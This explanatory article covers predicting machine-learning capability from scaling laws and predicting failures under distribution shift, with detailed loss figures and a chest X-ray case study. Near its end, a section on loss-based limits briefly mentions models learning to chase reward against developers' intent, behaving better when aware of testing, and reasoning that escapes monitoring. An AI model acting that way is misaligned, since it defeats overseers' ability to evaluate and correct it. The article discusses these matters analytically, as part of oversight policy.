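# Predicting capability gains and predicting failures under distribution shift in machine learning

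## What is being predicted, and what counts as a prediction

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People who build models predict two things about them. The first is how much more capable a model will become if its developers make it larger or train it on more data. The second is what a model will get wrong on data unlike its training data, a situation researchers call distribution shift. Some predictions of capability have been very accurate. Researchers disagree about whether predictions of failure can be as accurate, partly because they compare predictions of quite different things.

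### Training and testing

One example is a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested on images from different hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their classifier was a neural network, in effect a long formula with about seven million adjustable numbers, which turns an image into a probability of pneumonia. Training sets those numbers. At each step, the network processes some images, and the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, for the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the images' labels. The program then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

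A network this large can partly memorize its examples, so a low loss on the training images is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. As Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, developers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set that they check during training to catch memorization, and a test set that they don't use until the end. When many developers adopt the same test and scoring method, the test becomes a benchmark.

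Zech and colleagues scored their classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on held-out patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

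A distribution, written $p(x, y)$, describes how likely each combination of input $x$ (here an X-ray) and correct answer $y$ (pneumonia or not) is in a given setting. The held-out NIH and Mount Sinai patients are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The Indiana patients are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with a stage called pretraining. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out, the model works through a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It then incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The pretraining loss is the average penalty over a text of $T$ tokens:

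$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is $2^{\ell}$, so a model with a loss of two bits is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers and argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

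A pretrained model only continues text. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces a whole answer or carries out a task, a grader gives the result a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs. Pretraining loss does not capture what this later stage adds. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capability still rose over time, about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% interval, 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading labs' closed models. If it does even roughly, a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would still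 miss much of a model's future ability.

### Kinds of distribution shift

One can factor a distribution in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. For the X-ray classifier, $p(x)$ describes which images turn up, $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of pneumonia given an image, $p(y)$ is the overall share of patients with pneumonia, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what the images of sick and healthy patients look like. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by the factor that changes. In the table, $q$ stands for a probability that differs in the new setting.

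| Kind of shift | What changes | In symbols | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | Patients are younger |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y) \to q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia is rarer |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \to p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | Staff apply a stricter rule for recording pneumonia |
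| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | $\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y) \to \sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$ | More outpatients, fewer inpatients |

The move to Indiana involved all of these differences at once. Patients averaged 63.2 years old at Mount Sinai and 49.6 in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's labeling software used a looser rule than the other sites did, counting a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines used on inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

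Label shift matters more than it may appear to. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is ten times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without, at either hospital. By Bayes' rule, a Mount Sinai patient with that shadow has pneumonia with a probability of about 84%, and an Indiana patient with the same shadow has it with a probability of about 9%. The images of sick lungs have not changed, yet a classifier that reports 84% in Indiana is badly wrong. (Definitions in the literature vary here. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write label shift with $p(y \mid x)$ held fixed, which would make it a case of covariate shift; Castro and colleagues hold $p(x \mid y)$ fixed, as the table does.)

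Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each image stays the same, but this helps only if the model has learned the correct answers for the new images. Castro and colleagues note that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Concept shift is worse, because some of what the model learned from the old labels is now wrong.

Subpopulation shift can change a model's average score even if its performance on every group stays the same. If a classifier correctly classifies 90% of outpatients and 70% of inpatients, it scores 86% where outpatients make up four-fifths of the patients and 74% where they make up one-fifth. Anyone who knows the accuracy for each group and the new mix can compute the new average exactly. But accuracy is hard to estimate for small groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides CheXpert, a public collection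 of chest X-rays, into groups, the smallest of which has 506 of the 167,093 training images.

Developers may also fail to notice a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways to detect shifts in medical images. When the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients changed, tests that used only the classifier's outputs detected the change less than 5% of the time. Tests that compared features of the images did much better on most shifts of this type.

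### Targets of prediction

Average loss is the coarsest quantity to forecast. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of five models trained afterward with up to 113 times as much computing power. The largest error was 0.66%. The new models' data came from the same distribution as the old models' data, so the study tested forecasting across scale but not under distribution shift.

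A forecaster can instead predict an average score over many tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and gives a range around each model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores 155.07, with a range of 153.04 to 157.24. GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, scores 156.22, which is inside that range, so the score used to check a forecast is itself somewhat uncertain.

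A score on a single task, such as the share of problems a model will solve on a particular programming benchmark, is harder to derive from loss. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* illustrates why with a calculation borrowed from chip manufacturing. If a task takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes the whole task 36.8% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, which is often untrue of real tasks. But it shows how a tiny change in average accuracy can produce a large change in one score.

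Average accuracy on shifted data is another separate target, and the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is an example. Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. On each hospital's patients separately, the classifier scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The fall therefore seems to have happened because most of the classifier's apparent advantage came from recognizing the hospital. The hospital is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings.

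Zech and colleagues tested this idea by training classifiers on data that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, AUC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai cases and 0.1% of NIH cases had pneumonia, AUC rose to 0.899 on the internal test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but a forecaster who looked only at internal scores would have wrongly expected the classifier trained on unequal rates to do better in Indiana.

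A forecast can also give the rate of one known kind of failure, chosen before the test. For a screening tool, false alarms are an obvious choice. At a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the classifier trained on both hospitals also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

The remaining kind of failure is one nobody has listed. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays with 100% accuracy. They learned why only after looking through images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. Since pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, a classifier could have used the scanner as a cue for disease. The study did not show that the pneumonia classifier made errors this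 way, but it showed that a network could detect a possible source of error unknown to the people testing it, who could hardly have estimated the resulting error rate in advance.

### What makes a prediction good

A forecast is a statement made before the outcome is known, while a retrospective fit is a curve drawn through known outcomes. The two can look identical on a chart, but a good fit is weak evidence of a good forecast. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out that a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any set of past points perfectly.

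Suppose a developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The developer then draws three curves as functions of $k$, the number of tenfold increases in computing power, and later trains a model with 100,000 units. All the numbers are invented.

| | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
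| Curve with a floor: $2 + 2^{-k}$ | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Parabola: $3 - 0.625k + 0.125k^2$ | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Curve without a floor: $3 \times 0.866^{k}$ | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 1.46 |

The parabola fits the old points exactly, but its prediction for the new model is off by 0.95. The curve without a floor fits the old points to within 4%, and its prediction is off by 0.59. A forecaster who repeated the last measurement, 2.25, would have been off by only 0.20.

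Real data behave similarly. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the settings that fit past points best generally do not extrapolate best. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent estimates of one curve, each based on 128 small training runs. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, largely because each implied a different floor.

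A forecast must therefore at least be stated in advance. It should also come with a range, because random variation will push the outcome above or below a single predicted value. Over many forecasts, ranges given as 90% likely should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. Someone then has to score the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand and compare it with a simple alternative. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) includes both steps among its principles and observes that forecasters often break such principles, even in academic work.

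The usual simple baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". For the X-ray classifier, "no change" means expecting a score of 0.931 in Indiana, which is off by 0.116. Expecting the score on Mount Sinai's patients alone, 0.805, would have been off by only 0.01, but that baseline is easy to pick now that the answer is known.

Extrapolating a trend can also produce a poor prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about a seventh of the later yearly improvement. A line with a bend in February 2026 fits the data much better, but it was fitted after the fact, so its forecasts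 have to be judged on later models.

These standards apply equally to gains and to failures. A claim in circulation since 2022 is that loss is predictable and specific behavior is not. But a fair test has to compare targets of similar detail, since average loss and a failure nobody listed in advance differ in much more than whether they are gains or failures. The question is whether developers, using only what they know beforehand, can forecast how a model will fail on shifted data as accurately as they can forecast what it will gain from more or better training. If they cannot, a further question is whether the cause is failure itself, the shift, or how detailed each forecast is.

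## Predicting pretraining loss from model size, data and compute

Pretraining loss probably has the best forecasting record of any measure of a language model. When developers train a series of small models by the same method, loss usually decreases along a smooth curve as model size increases. Developers can extend that curve to estimate the loss of a larger model that they can afford to train only once. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law.

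### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose loss is proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Doubling $N$ then multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from 50 billion to 100 billion. Each further 5% reduction in loss therefore requires doubling the number of parameters again. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

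In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. In each case, error fell roughly as a power law in the amount of data. Better network designs reduced error but did not seem to change the power law's exponent.

The exponent of 0.076 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom were then at OpenAI. They fitted separate power laws for parameters, data and training compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded from these fits that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

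After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion, contrary to the 2020 study. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about as much compute. They attributed the earlier advice partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the training steps shrink. The 2020 study had used one schedule for every run instead of matching it to the run's length, so even a very regular curve can depend on a detail of the training method.

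### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues combined the effects of size and data in one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty how a sentence beginning "My sister's name is" will continue. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, which lets it represent only some of the patterns in text. The third is the loss added by finite data, since the model can't learn patterns that appear too rarely in its training data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

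The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, they give:

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The loss is in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. A loss of 1.94 nats is about 2.8 bits, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99$. Compared with the model at 1.94, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03, and its smaller training set raises it by 0.09.

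Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, or about six per parameter for each token. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times the compute. Under the formula, this would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81, halving the part of the loss above the floor.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that these constants fitted the points badly, and that the published error ranges were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. A member of the original team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

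| Model | Constants | Floor | Cost of finite model | Cost of finite data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Original | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| | Corrected | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | Original | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| | Corrected | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

For Chinchilla itself the correction makes little difference, but the gap doubles for a model ten times larger trained on ten times the data. The correction also changes the advice. With the original constants as printed, the best use of Chinchilla's compute would have been a model of about 33 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what the team actually trained. (The team had based its choice mainly on two other methods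 of analysis, which the correction left alone.)

### The forecast for GPT-4

All the fits above describe models that already existed, but OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023, before training finished. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve of the form $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, where $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the floor, to small models trained by the same method. None of these models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of its partial results. The final loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted.

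This extrapolation is far longer than the 113-fold one in particle physics described earlier, but it has some limits as evidence. OpenAI published the forecast together with the outcome, so outsiders have only the company's account of when it made the forecast. The report also shows the match in a chart without giving the size of the error.

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. This code is probably distributed somewhat differently from the code and prose a model trains on, so the forecast may have involved a mild distribution shift. But the researchers also measured the small models' loss on this code, so they fitted the curve to the same distribution they wanted to predict. Developers can't do this when they don't know what new data a model will encounter.

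### The break in 2026

The 13 OpenAI losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 also come from held-out company code. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

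Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that such figures are averages of natural logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives a more intuitive measure, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token. This probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of this improvement is recent. In the two-line fit by Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward. A forecaster who extended the first line by nine months would have predicted a fall of $0.022 \times 0.75 \approx 0.017$, while the second line falls by $0.156 \times 0.75 \approx 0.117$. The error of about 0.10 is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and only slightly smaller than the error from predicting no change.

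How sharp the break looks depends on how one fits the earlier trend. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Progress was also uneven before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, at 0.876.

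None of this shows that a scaling law failed. A scaling law holds only for a fixed recipe, meaning a particular network design, training method and mix of data. If $f_r$ is the law for recipe $r$, the loss of a company's newest model at time $t$ is

$$L(t) = f_{r(t)}\big(C(t)\big)$$

where $r(t)$ is the recipe in use and $C(t)$ is the compute spent. The researchers who forecast GPT-4's loss knew both. Anyone extending OpenAI's trend in early 2026 had to guess both, which means guessing at future spending and future inventions.

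The formula also limits the possible causes of the break. If the recipe stays fixed and compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. If the fall speeds up instead, compute must have grown faster, the recipe must have improved, or there must be a measurement error. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka would like to see it redrawn with training compute on that axis. Without that version, outsiders can't tell whether each recipe's own law held.

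### Explanations for the break

AI itself may be one source of better recipes, since it now does part of the research at the leading labs. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times faster at the start of 2026 and later about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. (Its author has since updated these views.) Even if the rate at which loss falls rose in direct proportion to engineering speed, a factor of 1.6 would raise the old rate only from 0.022 to 0.035 a year. AI would have to speed up research much more to explain most of the break, perhaps by supplying ideas as well as writing code.

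A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as bringing together two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left time for another large run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

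The backlog may be larger than the old rate suggests. Two years of progress at that rate comes to only 0.044, well under half of the 0.117 by which the second line falls in nine months. But if OpenAI was holding back improvements, that rate is too low, because it covers the years in which the backlog built up.

gw's account also includes renewed scaling. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a long pause in which AI companies made little progress in scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more compute, but OpenAI soon retired it. When such a pause ends, loss can fall quickly. In the Chinchilla formula, starting from Chinchilla itself, a tenfold increase in compute divided evenly between model and data lowers loss by 0.05 to 0.07, depending on which constants one uses. These figures don't carry over to OpenAI's code,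 which has a different floor, but they show that one large increase in compute can produce a visible drop.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a developer can also reduce loss without enormous runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who helped lead the 2020 scaling study, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, and many used far fewer. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another leader of the 2020 study, says improvements in algorithms have mattered more than the size of individual runs.

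The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. The small size matters more if later models have trained on text that happens to resemble the test set.

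A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the trend. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model incurs a total penalty of 25 nats on a short passage. If the old tokenizer divides the passage into 25 tokens, the average is 1.0 nat per token, but if the new one divides it into 20, the average is 1.25, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, its newer models would look worse than they are, which could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter and exaggerate the break. Tokenization could not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

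Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on datasets from different years. They used benchmark scores rather than loss on a fixed text, since each dataset would resemble that text to a different degree. OpenAI's test set consists of code, so a developer who trains on more code may lower the measured loss without improving prediction of other text as much. The gain on code would be real, but the measured loss would overstate the improvement in pretraining as a whole.

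### Anthropic's loss record

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which offers some protection against errors peculiar to OpenAI's test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

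Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, later had 0.237. Three internal models had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. This comparison may exaggerate the change, because Anthropic has not released the November model, and a released model with the same loss would come later. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. This makes it less likely that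 OpenAI's break is entirely an artefact, and it fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up after a pause.

Different explanations lead to different expectations about what comes next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model is at 0.732, which is 0.032 above the top of that range.

| Assumed yearly fall in loss | Reason to expect it | Time from 0.732 to 0.70 |
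|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | The trend before 2026 returns | 17 months |
| 0.057 | 2026 cleared a backlog, so the average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is the best guide | 7 months |
| 0.156 | The trend since February 2026 continues | 2 to 3 months |

### Loss and capability

Loss fell faster in 2026, but METR found no comparable acceleration in two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and an index of its own. Kaplan's figures show how far loss and ability can diverge. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models as available to the public, so comparisons between the two companies' models are rough.

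| Model | Loss (OpenAI's code) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

| Model | Loss (Anthropic's data) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
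| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower. Kaplan thinks loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, because later training can add so much capability.

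Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for example to work through a problem in steps. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and both indices let models write as much as is useful. OpenAI's models became much better at using long outputs in 2024 and 2025 while loss hardly changed, and then loss fell quickly in 2026.

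The indices could have risen at a steady pace throughout only if gains from long outputs slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That may have happened, since a company has limited staff and computing power to divide between the two, but it would be a convenient coincidence. If it did happen, benchmarks that require an immediate answer should show the speedup.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know what a model can do at that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a forecast made in advance, but "transformative capabilities" is too vague to score strictly.

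### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the losses as part of a policy proposal. AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki argues that loss summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike a benchmark, does not soon reach a maximum score. It can also give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

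Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a limit set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

Developers could also game the measure by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each of these can make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished model. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To make a finished model score worse on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. A limit could therefore also spoil loss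 as a forecasting tool, because the known relation between loss and ability comes from years when no developer had a reason to inflate the loss.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe by pushing companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores even when they conflict with what its developers wanted. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behavior on four models that went through this later training together. The models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better.

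Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could have improved its behavior during the audit. Kaplan also concedes that lower loss carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning to monitor. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

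## Predicting scores on particular tasks

Developers care about pretraining loss mainly because it helps predict how well a model will do tasks such as answering exam questions, writing working code or adding large numbers. Researchers call these downstream tasks because models are tested on them after pretraining. Forecasts of downstream scores have been less reliable than forecasts of loss. Some have come within about two percentage points of the actual score, but on many tasks no simple curve fits even the scores already known.

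### Two ways to forecast a score

The most common method has two steps. The forecaster first predicts the new model's loss from its training compute, using a scaling law like those above, and then converts the predicted loss into a score. For the second step, many researchers use a logistic curve, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write in a form equivalent to

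$$y = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $y$ is the score and $L$ is the loss. The constant $b$ is the score a model gets by guessing, $a$ is the most the score can rise above $b$, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score has risen by half of $a$, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test with four options per question has $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$, $L_0 = 2.0$ and $k = 20$. A model with a loss of 2.1 scores 34%, one with a loss of 2.0 scores 62.5%, and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 91%. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00 and the true loss is 2.02, the loss prediction is off by only 1%, but the predicted score is 62.5% and the true score is 55%. Any error in the fitted logistic curve is additional.

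The direct method skips the loss and fits a curve from compute to score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, propose

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. A score of 40% on a test with four options becomes $(0.40 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.20$.

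If $\alpha$ is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies $-\log Q$ by about 0.63. Starting from a score of 20%, this gives:

| Compute, relative to the starting model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 8% | 20% | 36% | 53% | 67% |

The score rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, although a single power law produces the whole curve.

OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but on some problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

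### Tasks without a regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often scores follow a regular curve. For 46 tasks on which an earlier study had tested a range of models, they checked whether the score was close to a linear function of the loss after a simple exponential transformation. They found this relationship on 18 tasks (39%).

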